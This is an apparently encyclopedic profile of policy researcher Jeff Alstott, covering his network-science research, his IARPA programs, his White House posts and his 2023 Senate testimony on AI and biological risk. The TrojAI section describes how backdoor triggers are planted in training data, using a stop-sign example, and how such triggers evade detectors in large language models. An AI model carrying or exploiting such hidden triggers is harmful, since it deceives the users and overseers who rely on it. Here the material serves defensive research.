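# Jeff Alstott: from network science to AI security policy at RAND

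## Career outline and published scientific research

Jeff Alstott is an American scientist and policy researcher, and the founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) at RAND, a nonprofit that does policy research for governments and other clients. He trained in complex networks, systems that researchers describe as nodes joined by links, and published research on the brain, statistics and invention. He also managed research for the US intelligence agencies and worked at the White House. His policy work is largely about the security risks of advanced technology, particularly AI.

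### Posts and degrees

According to *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, Alstott holds a bachelor's degree and an MBA from Indiana University and a doctorate from the University of Cambridge, where he studied complex networks. He held academic roles at MIT, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the World Bank and the University of Chicago. In government, he was a program manager at IARPA, where his portfolio included AI, biosecurity, and science and technology forecasting. He also served in the White House as Assistant Director for Technology Competition and Risks at OSTP and as Director for Technology and National Security at the NSC. At the time of the biography, April 2025, he was director of TASP, a senior information scientist and professor of policy analysis at RAND, and head of a technology forecasting program at the National Science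 Foundation.

The biography gives no dates for any of these posts or for his degrees, but the bylines of his papers show where he was in some years. *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (2009), by Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues, lists him in Indiana University's Program in Cognitive Science. *powerlaw* (2013), by Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, lists him at both the US National Institute of Mental Health and Cambridge, and credits a scholarship program that the National Institutes of Health runs with Oxford and Cambridge. *Inventors’ explorations across technology domains* (2017), by Alstott, Triulzi and colleagues, lists his affiliations in November 2017 as the Singapore university and the MIT Media Lab.

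The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates federal research policy. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's main forum for foreign and security policy, and its staff coordinates the departments involved.

His policy work also uses several AI terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Training sets those numbers through a vast amount of arithmetic, so policymakers often gauge a model's scale by the number of operations used to train it. The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

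### Simulated brain lesions

Damage of the same size can have very different effects in different parts of the brain. Alstott and colleagues tried to reproduce this in a computer model and to find out which features of a damaged site predict the harm. They started from a map of nerve fibers in five healthy men, made with diffusion imaging, a form of MRI. The map divided the cortex into 998 regions of about 1.5 square centimeters each. They modeled each region as a population of neurons, coupled the regions according to the strength of the fibers between them, and simulated the brain's activity with no task. They converted eight simulated minutes into the blood-oxygen signal that a brain scanner records, then correlated each region's signal with every other region's. Two regions whose signals rise and fall together have strong "functional connectivity," whether or not a fiber joins them directly.

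Before simulating any activity, the team treated the map purely as a network and deleted regions one at a time. When they deleted regions at random, the network stayed in one piece until almost nothing remained. When they deleted the region with the most connections at each step, it broke apart after about three quarters were gone. It split much sooner, after 164 deletions, when they targeted regions by centrality, a measure of how many shortest paths between other regions run through a given one. Control networks with the same number of connections per region but otherwise random wiring held together past 700 deletions. The weakness therefore comes from how the brain's wiring is arranged, with a few hubs joining separate modules.

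To study activity, Alstott and colleagues removed the 50 regions closest to a chosen point, about 5% of the cortical surface, and counted the pairs of surviving regions whose correlation changed significantly. The most damaging site in the right hemisphere was the anterior cingulate cortex, on the midline toward the front, where a lesion changed 26,384 of roughly 450,000 pairs. A lesion in the superior frontal cortex changed 21,448, while lesions in the visual and motor areas changed 1,621 and 1,851. They concluded that damage along the midline, in the frontal cortex and around the temporo-parietal junction, near the ear, has the widest effects. The effects around the junction were uneven, however. A lesion in the superior temporal cortex changed 11,253 pairs, while another, centered less than two centimeters away in the supramarginal gyrus, changed 830, the fewest of any site in the right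 hemisphere.

Across 22 lesion sites, the best single predictor of damage was how much of the default mode network a lesion destroyed. Its correlation with the various measures of damage ran from about 0.6 to 0.85. The default mode network is a set of regions that are most active when a person is at rest. Centrality predicted damage less well than the deletion test might suggest. It beat a plain count of connections on measures that include the destroyed regions. On the three measures that exclude those regions, and so capture only effects elsewhere in the brain, centrality correlated at 0.42 to 0.45 and the plain count at 0.44 to 0.54. The 2022 review *Whole-Brain Network Models* credits the study with showing that loss of the most central nodes causes the greatest deficit. That finding holds firmly for the structure of the network but only loosely for changes in activity outside the destroyed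 regions.

The model covers only the cortex and omits signal delays along fibers, damage to fibers that merely pass through a lesion, and any recovery afterward. It also cannot show a loss of speech or memory. Alstott and colleagues could only point out that the ranking of sites resembles what doctors see: midline damage can bring disorders of consciousness or deep apathy, while damage to the visual cortex mostly harms sight. The approach was not entirely new, since Honey and Sporns had already simulated localized lesions in the macaque, according to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, another 2022 review. Direct evidence from patients came later, when Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Brain hubs in lesion models*, studied 96 people with brain damage and could predict the shape of each patient's functional network from the location of the lesions. They found two kinds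 of critical site, whose loss shifts the network in different directions. A single count of changed connections cannot capture this difference.

### The powerlaw package

In a power-law distribution, the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a fixed positive number. Very large values are rare but not negligible. The standard deviation is undefined when α is below 3, and the mean is also undefined when α is below 2. Researchers have reported power laws in word frequencies, the masses of stars and bursts of brain activity. Alstott also studied these bursts.

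*powerlaw* is free Python software for testing claims that data follow a power law. Its statistical methods come mainly from *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007). Alstott and colleagues contributed a tool that performs the whole analysis in a few commands and supports many alternative distributions.

Real data seldom follow a power law over their whole range, so the software first looks for xmin, the value at which the power law begins. For each distinct value in the data, it fits a power law to everything from that value up and computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This is the largest difference, at any point in the fitted range, between the share of observations up to that point and the share the fitted law predicts. The software then chooses the value with the smallest distance as xmin.

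The exponent comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that makes the observed data most probable. Above the cutoff, the density of a continuous power law is

p(x) = ((α − 1) / xmin) · (x / xmin)^(−α).

For n independent observations, the logarithm of their joint probability is n ln(α − 1) − n ln xmin − α Σ ln(xᵢ / xmin). Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives n / (α − 1) = Σ ln(xᵢ / xmin), and therefore

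α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / xmin).

For the four values 1, 2, 4 and 8 with xmin = 1, the natural logarithms are 0, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which sum to 4.159. So α = 1 + 4/4.159, or about 1.96. The cutoff rule also favors xmin = 1, because the largest gap is 0.25 from that start, compared with 0.33 from 2 and 0.50 from 4. With four observations the estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.48.

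The formula is for continuous measurements, such as weights or durations, and the example assumes its four values are continuous. Counts need a different estimator. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to 10,000 artificial whole numbers with a true exponent of 2.5 and a cutoff of 1, they estimated the exponent at 4.46.

An older way to identify a power law was to plot the data on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line, but other distributions can look almost straight too. Taking logarithms of the power law gives ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant, a line with slope −α. A lognormal, which arises when many independent positive factors multiply together, gives a parabola, but if its spread is wide, the curve is too slight to see over a limited range of data. Fitting the line also introduces errors, because the bins at the far end of a histogram contain very few observations.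 On 10,000 artificial continuous values with a true exponent of 2.5, Clauset and colleagues got 1.39 from a line fitted to a histogram with equal bins, 1.19 with logarithmic bins, and 2.50 with maximum likelihood. Lines fitted to the cumulative distribution gave 2.48 and 2.49, but even an accurate slope is not evidence that a power law is the right description.

For that question *powerlaw* compares candidates. It adds up, over all observations, the logarithm of the probability under one distribution minus the logarithm under the other. A positive total favors the first distribution, and a p-value indicates whether the sign could be chance. Alstott and colleagues worked through three well-known datasets:

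- The numbers of people whom US blackouts affected between 1984 and 2002 gave an exponent of 2.27 above a cutoff of 230. The power law did not significantly beat even an exponential distribution (p = 0.15), which leaves little reason to call the data heavy-tailed at all. Fixing the cutoff at 1 would have moved the exponent to 1.22.
- For the number of connections per neuron in the worm *C. elegans*, the power law beat the exponential (p = 0.02). It could not be told apart from a power law that tapers off at the top, which is plausible in an animal with a limited number of neurons.
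- Word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, a textbook power law, fitted a lognormal about equally well (p = 0.43).

The method of Clauset and colleagues, on which the software is based, includes a separate test of whether the power law is plausible by itself, and rejects it when the p-value is 0.1 or less. Alstott and colleagues consider that test often irrelevant. Real data contain noise, so with enough observations any exact distribution will fail, and a distribution that passes may still fit worse than another. But comparing distributions identifies only the best of those tested, and someone can always invent one that fits better. Alstott and colleagues therefore recommend considering only distributions that some known mechanism in the field could produce, and running an experiment on the mechanism when the statistics are inconclusive. Both the fit and the comparison also assume that observations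 are independent, which is not true of the heights of mountains and their foothills, for example.

### Patents as a map of technology

In Singapore and at MIT, Alstott moved from studying neurons to studying patents. Patent offices sort inventions into classes such as "organic chemistry" or "hats", and citations between classes suggest which technologies draw on related knowledge. But large classes often cite each other simply because they are large, and citation habits change over the years, so raw counts are misleading. In *Mapping Technology Space by Normalizing Patent Networks* (2015), Alstott, Giorgio Triulzi, Bowen Yan and Jianxi Luo tried to remove these distortions from data on 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010.

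They compared the real citation record with what chance would produce. They grouped citations that shared the same citing year and the same cited year, kept citations within a class separate from those between classes, and shuffled the cited patents inside each group. The shuffle preserved how many citations each patent made and received, and how old the cited patents were, but randomized which classes cited which. They repeated it 1,000 times and measured how many standard deviations the real count for each pair of classes lay from the shuffled counts. They then corrected for the tendency of large classes to produce large deviations.

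The correction can reverse a conclusion. Patents in "Medical & Hygiene" cited "Electric Communication" 17,542 times, which put the pair in the top 3% by raw count. The shuffled histories averaged 63,826 such citations, so the pair fell into the bottom 3% after correction.

With 121 broad classes, about 20% of the 7,260 possible pairs were linked more strongly than chance would produce; with 629 finer classes, about 5% were. Different ways of measuring proximity, which had disagreed in the raw data, now largely agreed. Individual inventors tended to patent in pairs of classes that the map placed close together. Firms followed the map only modestly, which makes sense, since a firm can hire people or buy a company to enter an unfamiliar field. The map shows only whether two classes are close relative to their overall level of connection, so a technology on which everything else depends could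 appear to have no special tie to anything.

Alstott and colleagues then used the map to predict which domains inventors would enter next. They followed about 2.8 million inventors across 629 domains and defined the relatedness of two domains, R, as the share of years in which citations between them exceeded chance. Inventors were 250 times more likely to enter a domain with R = 1 than one with R = 0. About 92% of moves were between related domains (R > 0), though only 36% of all domain pairs were related.

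For every domain that an inventor had not yet entered, the forecasting model multiplied four probabilities drawn from past data, based on the domain's relatedness to the inventor's earlier work, its popularity, whether a former co-author had patented there, and whether the inventor had already cited it. Half the time, the domain that the inventor entered was in the top 2% of the resulting list, or about the first dozen names. A model with data only up to 1980 still ranked moves in 2010 well. The paper also reports a log-loss, a penalty for misplaced confidence, below 0.01, but this is weaker evidence than the ranking. Almost every domain on each list is one that the inventor did not enter, so giving all of some 628 domains an equal chance would already score about 0.012 if each counts as a separate yes-or-no forecast.

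Inventors who moved into the domains most related to their earlier work went on to patent up to 40% more there, but their patents received fewer citations on average. Alstott and colleagues warn that the citation pattern could be entirely an artifact. The data omit inventors who tried to enter a distant field but never obtained a patent there, and those who succeeded may be unusually talented or well funded. The pattern therefore may not be a good reason to advise inventors who want a breakthrough to move into distant fields.

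### Predicting rates of improvement

Alstott next worked on forecasting technologies themselves, a subject he also pursued in government. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) searched the patents of 30 technologies for features that predict how fast each technology improves. All 30 had a known record of performance, such as transistors per chip or energy stored per kilogram of battery. The team repeatedly fitted a regression to a random half of the technologies and tested it on the other half. The most reliable predictor, which accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates, was the centrality of the older patents that a technology's own patents cite. Roughly, a patent is central if many chains of citation run through it. The team again corrected this measure against 1,000 shuffled histories.

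That leaves room for large misses, which are visible in the figures for each technology in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). The rates below are exponential, so at 0.36 a year, performance doubles in a little under two years.

| Technology | Observed rate | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 0.375 |
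| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Microprocessors | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |

The estimates separate fast-improving technologies from slow ones, but for nine of the 30 they are off by more than a factor of two. For electronic computation, the error is equivalent to predicting a doubling every eight months when the actual doubling time was about two years.

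Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the method without Alstott in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They assigned the patents in the US system to 1,757 technology domains and estimated an improvement rate for each, from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. MIT News, quoting the researchers, described the result as covering "nearly all definable technologies". The estimates apply a relationship learned on 30 technologies to many that have no performance record of their own. For those, the prediction errors among the original 30 are the best available guide to how wrong an estimate might be.

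## Government service at IARPA and the White House

As a program manager at IARPA, Alstott commissioned and supervised other people's research. According to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, a staff page archived in December 2020, a manager develops a new approach to an intelligence problem, sets the goals, milestones and tests, and then runs the technical work, contracts and budget. Managers serve for limited terms, and a typical program lasts three to five years. ODNI, IARPA's parent office, encourages them to take risks and accept failure as long as they maintain their technical integrity, according to its *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity*.

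Outside teams do the research and independent testers judge it. DIVA, for example, was a program to build software that finds the few seconds of security video in which a person or vehicle does something of interest. IARPA picked six teams in January 2018, AIwire (2018) reported. The contractor Kitware and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, were to evaluate the teams' systems.

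### The programs he managed

The 2020 staff page lists Alstott as manager of DIVA, FOCUS and TrojAI. Terry Adams was managing DIVA in January 2018, and IARPA's *Dr. Seth Goldstein* (2019) shows Goldstein in charge of FOCUS in September 2019, so Alstott took over FOCUS within the following 15 months. He managed TrojAI from its first formal call for proposals, in May 2019.

FOCUS dealt with the lessons analysts draw from past failures. A review might conclude, for example, that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had considered more hypotheses. That is a counterfactual forecast, a claim about what would have happened under different circumstances. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that hardly anyone had measured how often such claims are right, so there was little evidence for the usual lessons. Because nobody can rerun history to check,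 the program had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, according to IARPA.

DIVA and TrojAI were AI programs, and FOCUS was about analytic methods. The portfolio in his biographies also includes biosecurity and technology forecasting, which none of the three covered. According to his biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, he also helped lead intelligence working groups on AI and belonged to an award-winning team on technology counterintelligence. The biography does not name the groups or the award.

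### TrojAI and the threat of hidden behavior

In the winter of 2018–19, IARPA asked industry to comment on a draft of TrojAI. The draft called for software that could scan about 1,000 AI systems a day without human help, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA looks to industry for help identifying tampering with AI systems*. The formal call, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), lists Alstott as IARPA's program manager, which confirms that he led TrojAI at its launch. It does not show who conceived the program or wrote the call, although program managers normally develop the concept.

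A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The call gives the example of an AI that learns to read traffic signs from labeled photographs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled as a speed limit sign. The trained AI still reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests. But anyone can make a self-driving car run a real stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign. The attack works best if the trigger is rare in normal use and the attacker controls when it appears.

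Guarding and cleaning training data to keep Trojans out is difficult because modern datasets can contain a billion items from many sources. Users also often buy a finished model or adapt a published one, and a Trojan can survive the adaptation. "The AI supply chain will probably always have holes," said Kiran Karra, a research engineer at Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that worked on the program. TrojAI therefore began with the case of a user who has the complete model and must decide whether to deploy it.

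The teams had to write software that took in a model, including its weights and source code, and returned the probability that it contained a Trojan. The software could run the model on sample inputs, but it could not examine the training data, compare the model with a known clean copy, or ask a human to judge. The call also ruled out a brute-force search through every possible trigger.

Some detection methods already existed in 2019. One changed the pixels of valid images until the model's answer flipped, then looked for suspiciously effective changes. But these methods looked for triggers at fixed positions in the image, such as a square in the lower left corner. TrojAI required detectors for triggers that vary from image to image, such as a sticky note on a stop sign, which can appear in different places, at different angles and in shadow.

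### Scoring the detectors

An independent team ran each detector on hidden models that the developers never saw. It scored the answers with the log score, the same measure as the log-loss in Alstott's patent forecasts. If y is 1 for a model with a Trojan and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability of a Trojan, the score is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If a model has a Trojan, a detector that puts the chance of one at 1% scores 4.61 on that model, while a detector that puts it at 50% scores 0.69.

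The target for each stage was halfway between the average log loss from guessing and a perfect score of zero. With equal numbers of clean and attacked models, always answering 50% gives 0.693, so the target was 0.347. A detector could reach it by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% for every model. When only 2% of the models have Trojans, always answering 2% gives 0.098 without detecting anything. Because this already beats 0.347, the call lowered the target to 0.049.

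The first stage was deliberately easy. Developers received about 1,000 example models, half of them with Trojans, along with the true triggers. The test set had 100 hidden models, and the software had 24 hours to inspect them, or about 15 minutes each. Every trigger was a polygon of a single color that covered between 2% and 25% of the object's surface. Later stages could have 1,000 hidden models and a minute and a half for each. In one possible stage, developers would get three example models, all clean, so they could not compare clean models with Trojaned ones.

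Under the call, the funded teams were to work together, meet weekly and publish their code. They could submit new software for testing up to once a week. The program supported eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time and 16 to 20 students and postdocs a year. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and the program released datasets that any researcher could use.

### What TrojAI had found by 2026

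The work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA added a second phase that covered more kinds of AI and attempts to remove Trojans as well as detect them. Kristopher Reese was program manager by November 2024, according to IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024). Alstott is not a listed author of the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). His documented role was to launch the program and manage it in its early years, and credit for the results belongs to the research and test teams and the managers of the later phase.

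Two main ways of finding Trojans emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when developers had examples to learn from. In large models, the traces of a Trojan become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger by working backward from the model's behavior. It needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

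Neither approach carried over easily from one kind of AI to another. A detector for image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each kind. Removing Trojans was even harder than detecting them. The teams could weaken a Trojan, but they could not be sure they had eliminated it without harming the model's normal performance.

The program also found Trojans that nobody had planted. A model may learn a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. IARPA had anticipated a version of this problem in its 2019 call, warning that naturally occurring errors would cause false alarms. It tried to limit these by requiring large triggers that work from many angles and in different light, and it hoped that planted Trojans could be reliably distinguished from natural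 errors. Reese and colleagues conclude instead that natural Trojans make it hard to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. This matters less to a user deciding whether a model is safe than to an investigator looking for a culprit, and some of the program's methods can help find both kinds of fault.

The program added large language models late because researchers needed models whose weights they could inspect. Meta released some of the first, LLaMA, in February 2023. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis." A trigger can now be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, not only a visible mark or a fixed phrase, and there are too many possible inputs for traditional detection. They recommend that organizations test models with dedicated teams of attackers, check where models and data come from, and monitor systems in use, because no single safeguard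 is enough.

There is therefore still no dependable test of the largest models for the kind of user the 2019 call was meant to help, who has a finished model and a single decision to make. TrojAI did produce working methods for smaller models, as well as public datasets that researchers elsewhere have used, but Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped to engage outsiders more.

### The White House posts

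Alstott was still at IARPA in December 2020 and had moved to RAND before President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, so his posts at the NSC and OSTP probably fell between those dates.

Jason Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security for part of that period. He had directed IARPA and founded a Georgetown University think tank on emerging technology. FedScoop reported that he was appointed in 2021 as deputy assistant to the president, deputy director of OSTP for national security, and coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC. Alstott also held posts at OSTP and the NSC. Matheny left to become president of RAND in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) published by Congress.

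Under Matheny's successor, Steve Welby, the White House said OSTP's National Security team was meant to strengthen the country's long-term competitiveness and reduce catastrophic risks from technology. The work on competitiveness included research strategy, intelligence on foreign science, supply chains, and controls on exports and investment. The work on risks covered nuclear, biological, cyber and autonomous technologies, along with pandemics and war. The phrase "competition and risks" in Alstott's OSTP title closely matches this division.

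He may have been on loan from the intelligence agencies. His Aspen Security Forum biography gives his White House title but also describes him as a member of the US Intelligence Community. Such loans are common at OSTP, which has long supplemented the staff it funds itself with staff from other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023).

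His work in these posts is much less clear than his work at IARPA. His biographies give his titles but do not link him to any particular decision. This matters most for the export controls of October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Alstott may have worked on them, since export controls were within the team's remit. Matheny himself had left three months before the rules came out. Crediting Alstott would require a document or a participant's account showing that he was involved.

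### Forecasting technology at the National Science Foundation

Alstott's forecasting program at the National Science Foundation (NSF) is Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO). NSF's original call for proposals, from June 2023, lists him as the responsible program officer. Like his patent studies, the program examines how fast technologies improve, but it also addresses the harder question of what a given investment would change.

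NSF's *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)* (2023) asks for models of a technology's capability (its best technical performance), production (how much of it people make) and use (how much of it they employ). A model of computer chips might take data up to 1980 and predict how powerful the best chips would be in 1990, how many chips factories would make, and which parts of the world would use them. The models should give probabilities and must forecast at least five years past their latest data.

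As in TrojAI, a score such as the log score measures the gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Researchers can test a model on years or technologies that were not used to build it, and compare it with a simple extrapolation of past trends to check whether the added complexity improves the forecast.

But these tests check whether a model predicts well, not whether it identifies causes. Suppose spending on a technology rises whenever its prospects improve. A model could then use spending to forecast progress accurately even if extra money had no effect, and an official who increased spending because of the model would waste the money. FOCUS faced the same difficulty because nobody can rerun history. One remedy in the APTO call is a controlled experiment, such as randomly assigning about 50 companies to different techniques for raising production. The call also acknowledges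 that early models may find only correlations or predict poorly outside the data used to build them.

A pilot project on AI, biopharmaceuticals, energy and critical materials, and semiconductors informed NSF's APTO program, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF-Funded Effort Seeking Data-Driven Approaches to Technology Assessment, Investment Concludes Pilot Year*. NSF launched APTO with $30 million. It later announced five awards, worth up to $51.4 million over five years, to Artemis Intelligence, Insilicom, Macrocosm, Northwestern University and the University of Chicago.

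The call is closed and archived, but research under the awards has continued. Jeong (2025), in *APTO*, describes one project, under way since September 2025, that is building measures and predictive models of how technologies evolve and how knowledge turns into products. The forecasts must reach at least five years ahead, so testing them against future events will take until the end of the decade or later. Until then, the evidence on whether the models work will come mostly from historical data.

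## Testimony and public statements on AI threats

On September 19, 2023, Alstott gave a US Senate subcommittee a detailed public account of the dangers of AI. He was at RAND by then but spoke only for himself. Two other former officials testified with him: Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Dewey Murdick, who ran the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded.

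### From the knowledge barrier to oversight

In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott argued that AI lowers the barriers to weapons that can kill on a large scale. He wrote that existing models could already help nonstate actors with attacks that would cause pandemics, and that better models would lower the barriers further, until one person acting alone could kill millions. Machines that make genetic material to order were also becoming cheaper and more common.

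Alstott told senators why biology worried him most, according to *Advanced Technology* (2023), the hearing record from the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain fissile material. A pandemic needs no such material because human cells produce more of the virus. In his view, information had therefore been the last barrier to causing one, and AI was bringing that barrier down.

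Alstott's testimony then covered the release of trained models. A developer can offer a model through a website and keep control of the weights, or it can publish the whole model. After publication, Alstott wrote, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped." A review that begins only after a model is public would come too late, so he wanted oversight of the hardware, the training and the release. He said this would strengthen US companies by making their products more reliable, but he offered no evidence.

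He recommended six federal actions:

1. Require operators of large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to report them to the government and secure them against intrusion. Operators would also apply know-your-customer rules, which oblige a seller to verify who a buyer is, to anyone running a very large computation.
2. Require developers of powerful AI to protect their models from theft and leaks during and after training. The threshold could be 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier model had used. The duty would also cover those who handle the hardware.
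3. Ensure that an independent assessor checks whether such a model, or its spread, would threaten national security. The checks would come before training, at regular intervals during it, and before deployment. An unsafe model could wait until its developer had fixed the problem.
4. Create a safe harbor in which companies and government can share safety and security problems and work on solutions.
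5. Set know-your-customer rules for companies that sell gene synthesis services or devices.
6. Require screening of synthesized genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs (the paired units of DNA), for its potential to cause disease. The government would support a universal screening system with continuous updates.

The numbers were suggestions. When Alstott spoke to the subcommittee, he gave the figure of 10,000 chips but left out the other two. Six weeks later, Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26 operations as a threshold.

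A rough calculation shows how the two AI thresholds fit together. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, and training uses 40% of that capacity. A cluster of 10,000 chips then performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second,

and needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days, to reach the threshold for a powerful model. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would need a cluster large enough to report. The government would thus know of the hardware before the model existed.

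The fit weakens as technology improves. If chips were ten times as fast, a cluster of 1,000 could train the same model in the same 290 days without reaching the reporting threshold. Alstott listed more efficient algorithms among the causes of AI progress, and these let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Both kinds of threshold would therefore need regular revision.

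### Who should regulate, and how

Senator Mitt Romney asked the witnesses whom the government should put in charge. Alstott thought existing agencies could handle most AI. The Department of Transportation, for example, could deal with self-driving cars, and the Department of Health and Human Services with medical uses. But he said no part of government had clear authority over a model that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed." Congress could give that job to an independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. He cared less about which agency Congress chose than that it understand the models technically and have the power to stop a release.

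Allen also favored considering a new agency or office, because regulators organized around particular uses are a poor fit for a general system that gives medical, financial and engineering advice. Murdick (2023) was more cautious in his written testimony. He wrote that a new agency might eventually be useful, but that it would take time and money to set up and Congress should not let that delay other work. He wanted to start by reviewing agencies' existing powers and collecting reports of harm from AI. Incident reports are a sensible basis for rules on frequent, small-scale harms, but they are less useful against the danger Alstott had in mind, because the first incident could be a pandemic.

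Senator James Lankford asked Alstott what "responsible AI" meant. Alstott replied that the phrase was too vague to regulate by. He said the Federal Aviation Administration does not need a theory of responsible rocketry to approve launches that point away from people's houses. A regulator could likewise begin with the largest AI threats to national security and public safety, on which he said Americans with different values largely agree.

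The comparison shows what he wanted from a regulator, but in 2023 nobody could make predictions about an AI model as reliably as engineers can calculate where a rocket is likely to come down. Alstott had told the subcommittee that the science of assessing models for dangerous capabilities was in its infancy.

Alstott addressed part of this gap later in the hearing, when Senator Maggie Hassan, the chair, asked what research could make AI fundamentally safer. He pointed to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Researchers try to learn how the model represents concepts, makes decisions and plans, which they would need to know before making strong claims about how it will behave. Alstott, who called himself "a lapsed neuroscientist", likened this to neuroscience without the surgery. His lesion study had relied on a similar advantage, since he could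 delete parts of a simulated brain at will.

He added that interpretability, like any other safety method, works in the long run only if it improves at least as fast as AI grows in power and complexity. Weight analysis in TrojAI, which worked best on small models, is one method that fell behind.

### Testing the biological claim

Alstott said in his written testimony, and repeated in his opening statement, that AI could already help someone start a pandemic. He was more guarded under questioning. When Hassan asked about the risk, he said that researchers were still working out how large it was. RAND was running an experiment to compare teams with and without AI, but he could not discuss the interim results. He also said that the classified record, which outsiders cannot check, included fairly recent "close-ish calls" with nonstate actors.

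Murdick disagreed at the same hearing. He said the information barrier was already very low because a motivated person could find a lot of scientific material online. He considered chatbots a convenience that brought this material together, "rather than a game-changing enabler." He wanted Congress to focus on physical materials and require screening of DNA orders. Alstott also wanted mandatory screening, so they disagreed about how much AI itself added to the danger and whether biological risks justified controls on models.

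RAND published the results of its experiment in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three people who played malicious actors in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Three extra teams with different backgrounds also had a chatbot.

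Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, four on biology and four on security. Because an attack fails if either part fails, the viability score was the geometric mean of biological and operational feasibility, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, compared with an ordinary average of 5.

AI made no significant difference to the teams' scores. Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25), according to the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan such an attack. This contradicts a plain reading of Alstott's Senate testimony from four months earlier.

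It was a weak test, however. Only four teams worked without AI, and Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. They did not measure how far the models were from being useful. Walsh (2024) suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND might have overstated its conclusion, since the teams only wrote plans.

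Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a larger experiment, this time in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the developers' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together modeled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no scientific instruction.

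Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). AI users also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

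So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Still, the low success rate in both groups matters for the argument between Alstott and Murdick. Participants had the equipment, materials and internet access, but only about one in 17 completed the core tasks. A lack of practical skill seems to have been a serious barrier for beginners, and the models of 2025 did not remove it. The trial provides little evidence about people who already have training.

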